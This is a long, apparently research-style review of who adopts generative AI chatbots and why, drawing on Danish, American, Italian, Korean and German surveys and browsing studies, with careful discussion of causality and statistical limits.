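In workplaces with a ban, use was about a third of the usual level, so some workers evidently ignored the ban. The gender gap in use was still about 80% of its usual size. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a study of Norwegian students that found men were more likely than women to keep using ChatGPT when it was forbidden.

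A later version of the paper separates the measures that employers took. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compare workers of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation:

| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of these | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
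| All three | 93% |

Chatbot use was higher where employers only encouraged it than where they only provided a company chatbot, although encouragement costs almost nothing. Anyone can open a free chatbot, so many workers may lack permission, or a sign that their employer wants them to spend time on it. Humlum and Vestergaard also point to Shopify, an online retail company that now treats using AI as a basic expectation of its staff.

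### How far is this causal?

Employers weren't assigned their policies at random, so workplaces that encourage chatbots may differ from others in ways that also affect use. Humlum and Vestergaard found that a firm's size, age, productivity and similar characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Their results didn't change when they controlled for these characteristics or for workers' tasks. Keen users might also be more likely to notice or remember a policy, but the results were similar when the researchers used colleagues' reports of it instead.

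These checks make it less likely that an obvious difference between firms explains the results, but other explanations remain. People who like new technology may choose employers who like it too. Managers may also start encouraging chatbots because their staff already use them. The 2025 paper says that employers' initiatives "greatly boost adoption", while the 2026 version calls the comparison "descriptive", which fits the evidence better. Encouragement and training probably raise use, but perhaps by less than the 36 points between 47% and 83%.

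A firmer answer would require a company to introduce training or encouragement in some randomly chosen offices before others. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a related experiment that offered Microsoft's Copilot to randomly chosen workers. The share who took it up depended heavily on which firm they worked for, which suggests that workplaces affect adoption but doesn't show which of their policies do.

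### How much time did users save?

Workers who expected ChatGPT to halve their time on tasks may have been too optimistic. If it halved the time spent on a third of a person's tasks, and all tasks took equally long, it would save about 16% of their working hours. In the 2024 survey, chatbot users reported saving 2.8%, or about an hour in a 37-hour week.

One reason for the shortfall is that the typical user opened a chatbot only every third or fourth day. But even on days when they used one, they saved just 6% to 7% of their time, so infrequent use explains less than a third of the shortfall. Savings were larger in marketing, at 6.8% of hours where employers encouraged chatbots, and smallest among teachers whose employers didn't encourage them, at 0.6%.

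These answers come from different workers in different years, and today's models can do far more than those of 2024. Still, a teacher who decided not to spend an afternoon learning ChatGPT because they expected it to save little time overall may have been right. The tasks a chatbot can speed up may be short or rare, and workers have to check what it produces. One lawyer told Fortune (2026) that she had tried AI for legal research, but even tools built for lawyers made things up.

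### When the employer provides the tools

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 32% at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About half (49%) said their organisation had adopted AI. Gallup asks about AI in general, so some of these employees may not use generative AI.

When employers do offer AI, ethical opposition is only one of several common reasons for not using it, according to Gallup's February 2026 survey. Kemp compares employees who don't use it at all with those who use it infrequently:

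| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Privacy is a common concern in both groups and barely distinguishes them. Ethical objections and doubts about usefulness distinguish them much better, so they more plausibly explain why some people never start. *Why your employees aren’t using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that employees also mentioned fears of being replaced and feeling unprepared.

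These reasons look very different from the Danish ones, mainly because the surveys covered different people. Humlum and Vestergaard asked about tasks in which workers expected to save time, which excluded people who saw no use for ChatGPT. Gallup's figures cover organisations that provide AI, which excluded most people whose employer forbids it. The Danish survey also did not include ethical objections as a possible answer. Neither set of figures covers the reasons of all workers who don't use AI.

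Managers seem to matter in the American data as well. Among employees who strongly agreed that their manager supports using AI, 78% used it at least a few times a week, compared with 44% of the others. Among those who strongly agreed that AI fits well with the systems they use at work, 88% used it that often, compared with 55% of the others. Like the Danish comparison, these are correlations, and people who use AI every day may find that it fits their work because they have adapted their work to it.

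In 2026, employers in Denmark still left much of the decision about how to use AI to their staff. Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026) found that almost half of employees said their employer provided AI tools, but half had no clear expectations for how to use them.

Even in software development, where generative AI is especially useful, some people don't use it. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, surveyed 204 software professionals in 38 countries, about 80% of whom used it for their work. The 38 non-users who explained why, in their own words, gave these main reasons:

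- 23% lacked the skills or the time to learn.
- 21% had no need for it.
- 19% thought the tools weren't good enough.
- 13% had security concerns.
- 10% faced restrictions from regulators or their organisation.
- 10% didn't know about the tools or what they could do with them.

Each percentage represents only four to nine people, and the researchers found respondents largely through their own professional contacts, so the order of the reasons could easily differ in another sample. The paper's range of 22.9% to 23.7% for skills and time is far too narrow, since even a random sample of 38 people would leave a range of roughly 10% to 37%. The survey does show that "no need" and "don't know how" occur even among people who work with computers all day.

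### Looking less competent

Some workers may avoid AI, or avoid using it openly, because they fear that colleagues will think less of them. Experiments suggest the fear is justified. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected to be seen as lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. Other participants did judge AI users that way, even compared with employees who got other help.

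How people see AI users can affect who gets a job. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) reports that in a hiring task with real incentives, people who didn't use AI hired AI users at a lower rate. But according to PsyPost, this difference disappeared when the job was a digital task well suited to AI, and people who often used AI were less likely to think other users lazy.

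In an experiment described in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers assessed the same piece of code, but those who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, two groups that also use generative AI less. They may risk more by using it, but this experiment can't show whether that is why they use it less.

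*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) cites research by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who admitted using AI, even when the work was equally good. The strength of this reluctance seemed to depend on the organisation's culture. That could help explain why Danish workers whose employers encourage chatbots use them so much more, since encouragement makes it safer to be seen using one. The Danish surveys didn't test this explanation.

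Most of this research measures what people think of AI users, as *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) points out. It doesn't show whether those opinions lead anyone to use AI less. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this directly by hiring 450 American freelancers to sort images. After giving a first answer, they saw an AI recommendation and could change their answer to match it. An evaluator would then help decide who got more work at double the pay. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker was and, for a randomly chosen group, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

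Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on AI was private and in 26.2% when the evaluator could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, so they gave up correct answers, and a better chance of more work, to avoid looking dependent on AI. They did this even though they knew the evaluator had been told to consider only how accurate they would be in the same task. Telling workers that the evaluator had been assured of their good record made no difference.

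Almog also found that workers mainly feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. When some of them later evaluated others, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. The experiment is strong evidence that people rely less on AI when their use is visible, but these workers received recommendations automatically and didn't have to decide whether to open a chatbot. The effect was also moderate, as people took the AI's advice about a seventh less often.

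In Pew's survey of the general public, only 14% of non-users gave fear of judgement as a reason, which suggests that judgement by others is not a main reason why people never start using AI. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because many of Pew's non-users are retired, and someone using a chatbot at home has no manager watching.

The penalty may affect how openly workers use AI more than whether they use it. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* reports that the penalty can lead employees to hide their use altogether, and Almog cites research in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey. Some workers whom surveys count as non-users may therefore be using AI.

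## Do the groups most likely to adopt also use it most?

Some groups that are likely to adopt generative AI also use it more once they start, but others don't. Older people adopt it less, use it less often and use it for fewer purposes. Richer American households are much more likely to adopt it than poorer ones, but among households that have adopted it, the richer ones use it for only slightly more purposes, if any. Men and women in the United States now adopt chatbots at nearly the same rate, yet more men use them every day.

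A digital divide is a gap between social groups in their access to a technology, in how and how skillfully they use it, or in how much they benefit from it. Two groups with equal adoption can therefore still differ in use, skill or benefit.

### The two parts of average use

A group's average use is the share of its members who use generative AI, multiplied by the average use among those users. In the US Household Pulse Survey, 57.1% of respondents said that someone in their household had used an AI tool in the past two months, according to Ford and Ford. These respondents chose an average of 2.4 purposes from a list of seven, so the average across all respondents is 1.37 purposes (0.571 × 2.4). The shares of all respondents who chose each purpose, from 36.0% for finding facts to 4.6% for a task they would otherwise have paid someone to do, also add up to 1.37.

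Two groups can have the same average use even if one has fewer but heavier users. If 80% of one group use a chatbot for two purposes each, and 40% of another group use one for four purposes each, both groups average 1.6 purposes per person, although most people in the second group don't use a chatbot at all.

Averages among users are hard to compare because people choose whether to become users. Imagine ten people who could use a chatbot for 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 purposes. If starting is easy, the eight people with at least one purpose start, and they average 2.6 purposes. If starting is hard, perhaps because their computers are slow, only the four with at least three purposes may start, and they average 3.75. Adoption has halved and the average number of purposes per user has risen, although nobody's needs have changed.

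When few people adopt, those who do may be unusually keen, which can hide a difference between groups. The opposite can happen when employers give everyone a chatbot, because the users then include people who wouldn't have chosen one.

### Adoption and breadth in American households

Ford and Ford used the Household Pulse answers to estimate how each characteristic is related to adoption among all 7,209 adults and, in a separate model, to the number of purposes among the 4,564 users. Each figure in the table compares people who are similar in the other characteristics and in race. Parentheses mark differences that are not significant at the 5% level.

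| Respondents compared | Adoption, in points | Purposes among users |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 to 39 with 18 to 29 | −15.2 | −14% |
| Aged 40 to 49 with 18 to 29 | −8.9 | −21% |
| Aged 50 to 59 with 18 to 29 | −13.3 | −29% |
| Aged 60 to 69 with 18 to 29 | −23.5 | −42% |
| Aged 70 and over with 18 to 29 | −32.6 | −42% |
| Some college with no college | +8.1 | +17% |
| Bachelor's degree with no college | +14.7 | +21% |
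| Graduate degree with no college | +25.8 | +26% |
| Income $25,000 to $34,999 with under $25,000 | (+3.9) | (+16%) |
| Income $35,000 to $49,999 with under $25,000 | (+5.0) | (+2%) |
| Income $50,000 to $74,999 with under $25,000 | +14.9 | (0%) |
| Income $75,000 to $99,999 with under $25,000 | +12.8 | (+5%) |
| Income $100,000 to $149,999 with under $25,000 | +16.0 | (+3%) |
| Income $150,000 or more with under $25,000 | +20.9 | +16% |
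| Women with men | −5.0 | −7% |
| Teleworkers with others | +12.7 | (+4%) |
| Metropolitan residents with others | (+1.5) | +10% |

The percentages in the last column differ from those in Ford and Ford's text because Ford and Ford read their regression coefficients directly as percentages. They used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, which estimates the logarithm of the expected number of purposes. Converting a coefficient to a percentage therefore requires raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power. For people aged 70 and over, the coefficient is −0.549, which gives 0.58, or 42% fewer purposes. Ford and Ford write that users aged 60 and over have approximately 54% fewer. Their shortcut works for small coefficients, such as −0.075 for women, but is very inaccurate for large ones.

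Age and education predict both whether people use generative AI and how many purposes they use it for. Among people aged 70 and over, 37.4% reported use, compared with 68.6% of those under 30, so the older group's adoption rate was 55% of the younger group's. If older users also have only 58% as many purposes, the older group, including non-users, averages about a third as many purposes per person (0.55 × 0.58 = 0.32). This estimate is rough because the adoption rates are unadjusted, while the difference in purposes is adjusted for other characteristics.

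Income is strongly related to adoption, but below the top bracket it has almost no relation to breadth of use. Ford and Ford conclude that income helps determine whether households adopt AI, but not how broadly they then use it. Income could still affect breadth, however. At most income levels, the margins of error allow for a difference of 10% or more in either direction. Poorer households that adopt may also be unusually keen, like the four people in the example above, and so match the breadth of richer ones. Ford and Ford modelled adoption and breadth independently, which doesn't correct for this.

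The 16% difference for the top bracket is also uncertain. It is only just statistically significant, and the estimate for households earning $25,000 to $34,999 is the same size but could easily be due to chance.

Telework predicts whether people adopt generative AI but not how broadly they use it, and the reverse is true of living in a metropolitan area. One possible reason for the telework result is that employers give many teleworkers software with AI built in, so even those with little interest in AI would end up using it. But the estimates for breadth, 4% and 10%, are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

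### What a count of purposes leaves out

The Household Pulse list measures how many purposes people use AI for, not how often they use it. Someone who asks a chatbot twenty factual questions a day counts as having one purpose, while someone who tried it once each for facts, brainstorming and a poem counts as having three. One of the seven items, AI built into another product, isn't a purpose.

The list of purposes also suits some households better than others. Schoolwork and work projects make up 24% of all the purposes respondents chose, and a retired person living alone has neither to do. That person would choose fewer purposes than average even if they used AI just as readily for everything else. Part of the 42% gap between the oldest and youngest users therefore comes from which purposes the survey counts.

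Respondents answered for their whole household, and larger households will tend to report more purposes. Ford and Ford did not adjust for household size. A 25-year-old who shares a house with three friends can report what all four do, while a 75-year-old widow who lives alone can report only what she does. This probably exaggerates the age gap in the number of purposes. Answering for the household probably also shrinks the gap between men and women, because a husband and wife who know what each other does should give the same answers.

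### How often people use chatbots

Pew asked people whether they use chatbots themselves and how often, which avoids both problems. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* gives daily use by age, Gottfried and colleagues give it by sex, and Pew Research Center gives it by race and ethnicity. The last column shows daily users as a share of all users.

| US adults, February 2026 | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Share of users who use them daily |
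|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 24% | 49% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 66% | 31% | 47% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 61% | 34% | 56% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 42% | 19% | 45% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| Men | 50% | 27% | 54% |
| Women | 47% | 20% | 43% |
| White | 46% | 20% | 43% |
| Hispanic | 49% | 26% | 53% |
| Black | 49% | 24% | 49% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 70% | 47% | 67% |

Adults under 30 are 4.4 times as likely as those aged 65 and over to use a chatbot daily. Most of this gap comes from adoption, since the younger group is 2.9 times as likely to use one at all. Among chatbot users, the younger group is also 1.5 times as likely to use one daily (2.9 × 1.5 ≈ 4.4).

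Older chatbot users use chatbots less often than younger users do. Because so few older people adopt chatbots, those who do may be unusually keen, but any such effect is too weak to reverse the age gap. It may still make the gap among users smaller than it would be if everyone used a chatbot.

The youngest adults are the most likely to adopt, but users aged 30 to 49 are the most likely to use a chatbot daily. People in that age group are more likely to have jobs, which may give them a reason to use one every working day. Users aged 50 to 64 are about as likely as users under 30 to use one daily.

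The gap in daily use between men and women, by contrast, comes mostly from how often users return. Men are 1.35 times as likely as women to use a chatbot daily, but only 1.06 times as likely to use one at all. Men are also more likely to say chatbots help their productivity (35% of all men and 25% of all women, according to Gottfried and colleagues). That is about 70% of male users and 53% of female users. People who find chatbots helpful probably return more often, but frequent use may also make people better at using them.

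Asian adults are about 1.5 times as likely as white adults to use chatbots, and Asian users are about 1.5 times as likely as white users to use them daily.

### Attitudes and frequency among younger Spaniards

In *Correlational and Configurational Perspectives on the Determinants of Generative AI Adoption*, Pérez-Portabella, Arias-Oliva and colleagues (2025) used data from a large national survey to study how often 1,533 Spaniards born after 1980 used generative AI. People used it more often if they found it useful, liked trying new things or knew more about it. The youngest generation used it more often than those born in the 1980s and early 1990s, and people who saw a greater need for regulation used it less often. Privacy concerns had no clear link with how often people used it.

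The researchers used ordered logistic regression, which in its usual form assumes that a characteristic has the same effect at every step of a scale. If the scale runs from never to very often, the method assumes that a person's sex affects whether they use generative AI at all as much as it affects whether they use it often. The American results give reason to doubt this, because sex has little to do with whether people use it at all and much more to do with how often they use it.

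Their second method, which doesn't make this assumption, looks for combinations of characteristics that tend to go with an outcome. It found 17 combinations that lead to use and eight that lead to non-use. The combinations for non-use were not simply the reverse of those for use. Privacy concerns and sex mattered in some combinations, so a worry with no effect on average could still matter for some people. But eight characteristics can be combined in many ways, and some of the 25 combinations may not appear in another sample.

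### What people use it for

Savoldi and colleagues asked 1,533 chatbot users in Italy how often they used chatbots for each of six purposes, scoring the answers from 0 (never) to 3 (weekly). They then estimated how frequency of use for each purpose was related to age, sex, education, social position, training, experience with older language tools and self-rated knowledge.

Learning and looking up information were the most frequent purposes, with average scores of about 2.1. Just over half of users did each of these every week. Leisure, which included asking questions for fun or company, averaged 0.74.

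| Characteristic | More frequent use for | Less frequent use for | No clear link with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | learning, creating content, getting ideas | – | looking up information, leisure |
| Experience with older tools | creating content, getting ideas | – | leisure |
| Aged 65 and over | looking up information | creating content, getting ideas | – |
| Being a woman | – | five of the six purposes, most of all problem solving | creating content |

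The relationship between age and use depends on the purpose, which a single measure of frequency would hide. Older Italians use chatbots less for writing and ideas, but those aged 65 and over use them more for looking things up than younger users with similar characteristics do. The pattern is similar in the United States, where about 87% of chatbot users aged 65 and over search for information with them, almost the same share as among all users. Savoldi and colleagues worry about this because older users rate their own ability to recognise errors much lower than younger users do, and errors matter when looking up facts.

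Women used chatbots less often for every purpose except creating content, where the difference could be due to chance. The largest gap, in problem solving, was 0.38 on the four-step scale, or a little over a third of the distance between monthly and weekly use. It remained after the researchers accounted for training, experience and self-rated knowledge. Women also used chatbots for a median of four out of 24 activities, compared with six for men. But 60% of women's activities were for work or study, compared with 52% of men's, so women do not appear to be less serious users. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that anxiety about technology makes women more cautious and less likely to use chatbots playfully, but they did not test this.

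Their main conclusion is that training helps people use chatbots for more valuable things. They regard learning, creating content and getting ideas as active uses that build a person's skills or earning power, and looking things up and leisure as more passive. They describe this division as exploratory, and some uses don't fit it. For example, a tenant who looks up the notice period in a rental contract may save a month's rent, while generating birthday verses counts as creating content even though it probably builds little skill.

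The result also doesn't show that training changes what people do. Savoldi and colleagues counted online tutorials and other self-directed learning as training, and people who already want a chatbot to write reports have more reason to watch a tutorial on doing so.

Social status may also affect what people use chatbots for. *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Curry and Hovy, 2025) drew on a survey of 1,000 American and British adults and 6,482 prompts they had actually used. According to Ford and Ford's summary, higher-status people used chatbots more often. They also used them more for writing, coding, data analysis and professional tasks, while lower-status people used them more for entertainment and general knowledge. Higher-status users also wrote shorter, more abstract prompts.

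Ford and Ford take this to mean that people of lower status get less productive value from chatbots. The difference in purposes makes that plausible, but much of that difference may come from people's jobs, since an analyst has data to analyse, unlike a bus driver. The difference in prompts is weaker evidence of skill. Ford and Ford see short prompts as a sign of greater command of language, but a chatbot often gives a better answer to someone who explains their situation at length. To show that one group benefits less, a study would have to measure what people got from the conversation, such as the quality of a letter or the time they saved.

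### Who saves time at work

Suh and Oh (2026), economists at the Bank of Korea, measured one such benefit in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. They surveyed 5,512 Korean workers aged 15 to 64 in May and June 2025. In the week before the survey, 37.4% had used generative AI for work, and these users reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average. Across all workers, the saving was 1.4% (0.374 × 3.8%). About half of the users saved almost no time.

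Many of the characteristics that predicted adoption did not predict time saved among users:

| Korean workers compared | Adoption, in points | Time saved among users, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 to 29 with 50 to 59 | +31.6 | (+0.9) |
| Aged 30 to 39 with 50 to 59 | +22.6 | (−0.7) |
| Four-year degree with high school | +12.8 | (+0.9) |
| Doctorate with high school | +33.3 | (+0.9) |
| Men with women | +6.7 | (+0.2) |
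| Each extra ten years of work experience | (+1.3) | −1.0 |

Parentheses again mark differences that are not significant. A graduate is more likely than a worker with only a high school education to use generative AI, but not clearly more likely to save time with it. But these estimates are imprecise. For workers in their twenties, the margin of error runs from about one percentage point less time saved to three points more, a wide range when the average saving is 3.8%.

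The age result compares younger and older workers with the same amount of experience, but a 55-year-old usually has decades more experience than a 25-year-old. An extra 25 years of experience goes with about 2.4 points less time saved. So young workers may save noticeably more time in practice, perhaps because they have more to learn from a chatbot or do more of the tasks it speeds up.

Suh and Oh also report that users save more time in occupations where more people use generative AI, which would mean that adoption and benefit go together. But the largest average saving they give for any major occupation group is about 2.8%, for professionals, and users as a whole can't average 3.8% if no group of users averages more than 2.8%. The occupational figures may include non-users. If so, higher adoption would raise a group's average saving even if users in every occupation saved the same amount.

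### Use that computers recorded

All these results depend on what people remember and are willing to report. Browsing records avoid both problems, but they miss activity on devices that researchers aren't tracking.

Kacperski, Ulloa and colleagues (2023), in *Who are the users of ChatGPT?*, combined a survey of 1,068 Germans with records of the websites they visited on personal computers and phones between November 2022 and July 2023. Of these people, 135 (12.6%) visited ChatGPT. Half of the 135 spent less than 11.5 minutes on it in total, but the mean was 121 minutes. One person spent 39 hours on it, about 14% of the 135 users' total time.

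An average among users can therefore reflect a few enthusiasts more than the typical user, and a single enthusiast could give a group a high average. Kacperski and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing the logarithm of visits and time, which gives extreme values less weight. The lightest user had ChatGPT open for about two seconds, and might well have said in a survey that they had never used it.

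Younger and better-educated Germans were more likely to use ChatGPT, but the researchers found no effect of sex or income. People who wrote more, used more social media or knew more about politics were more active on ChatGPT, while those with full-time jobs or more children were less active. The researchers had expected this because work and childcare leave less time to learn a new technology.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) used a much larger dataset, covering the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. The share of households that had ever visited ChatGPT rose from 9.3% in late 2023 to 16.3% a year later. ChatGPT's share of all browsing time grew proportionally more, from 0.14% to 0.40%.

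Dividing the second pair of figures by the first gives the share of browsing time that households that had tried ChatGPT spent on it. If they browsed as much as other households, that share was about 1.5% in late 2023 and 2.5% a year later. Use among adopters grew by about 60% while their number grew by 75%. Average use rose even as many new users joined, so either the newcomers were keener than late starters might be expected to be, or earlier users increased their use enough to make up for the newcomers' lighter use.

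The gaps in adoption by income and age widened over the period, which Blank and colleagues describe as a growing divide. But a gap in percentage points usually widens while a technology is new. If adoption doubles from 8% to 16% in one group and from 4% to 8% in another, the gap grows from 4 points to 8, even though adoption grew at the same rate in both.

They also found that a household's browsing before ChatGPT existed helped to predict whether it would adopt the tool. For each household, they calculated the share of 2021 browsing time spent on websites such as Wikipedia, where ChatGPT could help with at least four of five main activities. Households one standard deviation higher on this measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. The effect is modest, but it supports the idea that some people who say they have "no need" of a chatbot do have fewer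 tasks for it.

### Where the studies disagree

The gap between men and women varies most between studies. The median Italian woman reported a third fewer activities than the median man, American women in the Household Pulse Survey reported 7% fewer purposes than men, and Kacperski and colleagues found no difference in Germany. The household question is probably part of the reason the American gap is small. The German sample was too small to rule out a gap of the usual size. If men's rate of use had been 22% higher than women's, as in the large international review, about 13.8% of the German men and 11.3% of the women would have visited ChatGPT. With about 500 people of each sex, the study could easily have missed that 2.5-point gap.

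The surveys also rank racial groups differently, and the purposes each survey lists seem to matter. In the Household Pulse Survey, Black and Hispanic users had about 10% fewer purposes than white users, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level. In Pew Research Center's figures, they had more. Adding up the shares for eight purposes outside work and dividing by the share of users gives about 3.0 purposes per white user, 3.5 per Black user, 3.6 per Hispanic user and 3.8 per Asian user. Pew's list includes news, diet, emotional support and companionship, all more common among Black and Hispanic adults than among white adults. The Household Pulse list names none of these. When Pew asked about searching for information, making images and doing tasks at work, white, Black and Hispanic adults gave similar answers. Ford and Ford also compared people of similar age, income and education,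 which Pew's table doesn't do.

Education is clearly linked to breadth of use in the United States but only weakly in Italy. This may be partly because the American figures compare people who never went to college with holders of graduate degrees, while the Italian figures compare all graduates with everyone else. Selection may also matter, since the Italians without degrees had volunteered for an online questionnaire about language technology and were probably keener on it than most people with the same schooling.

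Findings about income and adoption may differ because researchers control for different things. In the United States, adoption rises with income even among people of similar age and education. In Korea, it also rises with income in the raw figures, but the link disappears when Suh and Oh compare workers with similar occupations, education and other characteristics. Ford and Ford had no measure of occupation apart from telework, so part of their income effect may reflect the kind of work that well-paid people do.

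*The AI Gap* and the Household Pulse results on income and breadth don't necessarily conflict. A rich household and a poor one can each use a chatbot for two purposes, even if the rich one uses it daily for reports and spreadsheets and the poor one uses it occasionally for jokes and facts. Social status can also reflect education and occupation, and education does predict breadth in the Household Pulse survey.

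Full-time employees in Germany were less active on ChatGPT, whereas teleworkers in the United States are especially likely to adopt AI. The German researchers tracked only personal devices, so they missed ChatGPT use on office computers, which may explain the result better than a lack of time. Differences in measurement less easily explain why Germans in rural areas were more active on ChatGPT while Americans in metropolitan areas reported using AI for more purposes. The German result comes from 135 users in ChatGPT's first eight months, so it may be due to chance.

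## Will non-users start later, and what changes their minds?

Many more people will probably start using chatbots, but most American non-users don't expect to do so within a year. If every non-user who thinks they are at least somewhat likely to start did so, and no current users stopped, about 60% of US adults would use one by early 2027. Training and pressure from employers can get people to try generative AI. Whether they keep using it is much less certain, because few experiments have followed them for long enough to find out.

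### Growth so far

The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). That is nearly 11 percentage points a year. The actual rise was probably larger, because Pew changed its question wording and the 2024 figure includes people who had tried a chatbot and stopped.

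Non-use of chatbots has fallen by as much as the share of adults who had heard nothing about them. Gottfried and colleagues report that this share was 28% in 2024 and 13% in 2026. Another 38% in 2024 had heard of chatbots but never used one. The equivalent share in 2026 was also 38% (51% non-users minus the 13% who had heard nothing), assuming that everyone who had heard nothing was a non-user. Some of the 2024 group have since started using chatbots, and newly aware people have taken their place. But with only 13% still unaware, any further large rise in use has to come mostly from people who know about chatbots but haven't used them.

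Older people have recently been catching up. These shares for ChatGPT come from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026):

| US adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 33% | 43% | 58% | 61% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 21% | 27% | 41% | 55% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 13% | 17% | 25% | 37% |
| Aged 65 and over | 4% | 6% | 10% | 19% |

Nearly half of users aged 65 and over had probably started within the previous year. Growth among the youngest adults slowed to 3 points, though the new wording may explain part of the slowdown, since it has the largest effect in the group where most people have already tried ChatGPT.

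Another estimate shows a similar pace. *What is Generative AI Worth?* estimates that 98 million American adults used generative AI in July 2025 and 115 million in March 2026. Out of about 267 million adults, that is a rise of roughly 6 percentage points in eight months.

### What non-users expect to do

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked non-users how likely they were to use a chatbot in the next 12 months. The last column shows each share multiplied by 51%, the share of adults who are non-users.

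| Answer | Share of non-users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very likely | 5% | 3% |
| Somewhat likely | 16% | 8% |
| Not sure | 12% | 6% |
| Not too likely | 27% | 14% |
| Not at all likely | 40% | 20% |

If every non-user who is at least somewhat likely to start did so, use would rise by about 11 points (0.21 × 51 = 10.7), to 60%. If only those who are extremely or very likely started, it would reach 52%. Adding everyone who isn't sure would bring it to 66%.

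Eleven points is also about how much use has grown each year. For that growth to continue for another year, nearly all the non-users who say they are at least somewhat likely to start would have to do so, or others would have to change their minds. For it to continue for two years, some people who now say they are unlikely to start would have to do so.

Stated intentions can be too high, because people can say "somewhat likely" without committing to anything. In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran reviewed studies of health behaviour such as exercise and cancer screening. He found that, typically, 47% of people who intended to do something didn't do it, and 7% of people who didn't intend to did it anyway. If the same rates held for chatbots, about 16% of non-users would start within a year, leaving aside those who aren't sure, and the share of people using chatbots would rise by about 8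 percentage points. Trying a chatbot is much easier than taking up exercise, though, so more people may follow through.

Stated intentions can also underestimate later use. People can't plan to use something they know nothing about, and they don't foresee a new job or a grandchild who shows them how ChatGPT works. *When Less Is More* (2026) describes a company that opened an AI assistant to its staff on 1 March 2025. By the end of that month, only 14.8% of employees had asked it anything. After the company formally required its use, the share reached 46% by the end of April. An employee who told a pollster in March that they were unlikely to use AI could have been using it within weeks. However, asking a first question doesn't show that employees found the assistant useful, since they could have typed anything to meet the requirement.

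### People who stayed off the internet

In 2000, about half of American adults were online, roughly the share who use chatbots now. Pew surveyed the other half, and 57% said they didn't intend to go online. Their views were similar to those of people who don't use chatbots today. 54% thought the internet was dangerous, 51% didn't think they were missing anything, 39% said it was too expensive and 36% found it confusing.

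In 2013, 15% of adults were still offline. When asked for their main reason, 34% of them said the internet wasn't relevant to them, 32% found it difficult or frustrating or worried about things like hackers, 19% mentioned cost and 7% lacked access. Only 8% of them wanted to start using it, yet the share of adults offline has since fallen to about 5%.

These totals don't show how many people changed their minds, because some non-users died and young adults who had grown up online replaced them. Following one generation gives a better idea. In 2000, 39% of Americans aged 30 to 49 were offline. By 2021 most of that generation were aged 50 to 64, and only 4% of that age group were offline, so roughly nine in ten of its non-users must have gone online. In 2000, 86% of people aged 65 and over were offline, and many of them never went online.

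If chatbots followed the same course, most non-users of working age would start within 20 years, whatever they expect now. But there are several reasons to doubt that this will happen.

Staying offline became harder because banks, employers and governments moved services online and closed offices. So far, few people outside work need a chatbot to get something they used to get another way. The internet also became more useful to each person as others joined, whereas a chatbot can correct a letter equally well if you are its only user. AI summaries in search results give non-users some of the benefit without a chatbot, so they have less reason to start.

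On the other hand, starting to use a chatbot costs most Americans far less than going online did in 2000.

The internet is also a convenient example because nearly everyone ended up using it. A technology can be cheap, easy to use and well known and still not appeal to most people. Amazon released its Echo smart speaker in 2014, but Gottfried and colleagues found that only 35% of US adults had a smart speaker of any brand in 2026.

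### How people learn what a chatbot is worth

Non-users who try a chatbot have to judge from a few answers whether it is worth using again. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, built a mathematical model of this process:

1. A person starts with a belief about how valuable ChatGPT would be to them, and is more or less uncertain about it.
2. Whenever they need to look something up, they choose between ChatGPT and a search engine. The more valuable they believe ChatGPT is, the more likely they are to choose it.
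3. If they use ChatGPT, the result gives them a signal of its true value. The signal is noisy, because a chatbot that usually helps someone can still give them a bad answer.
4. They move their belief towards the signal. They move it further if they were very uncertain, and less far if the signals they get are noisy.

The last step follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

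new belief = old belief + *w* × (signal − old belief)

Here *w* is the uncertainty divided by the sum of the uncertainty and the noise, both measured as variances (squared standard deviations).

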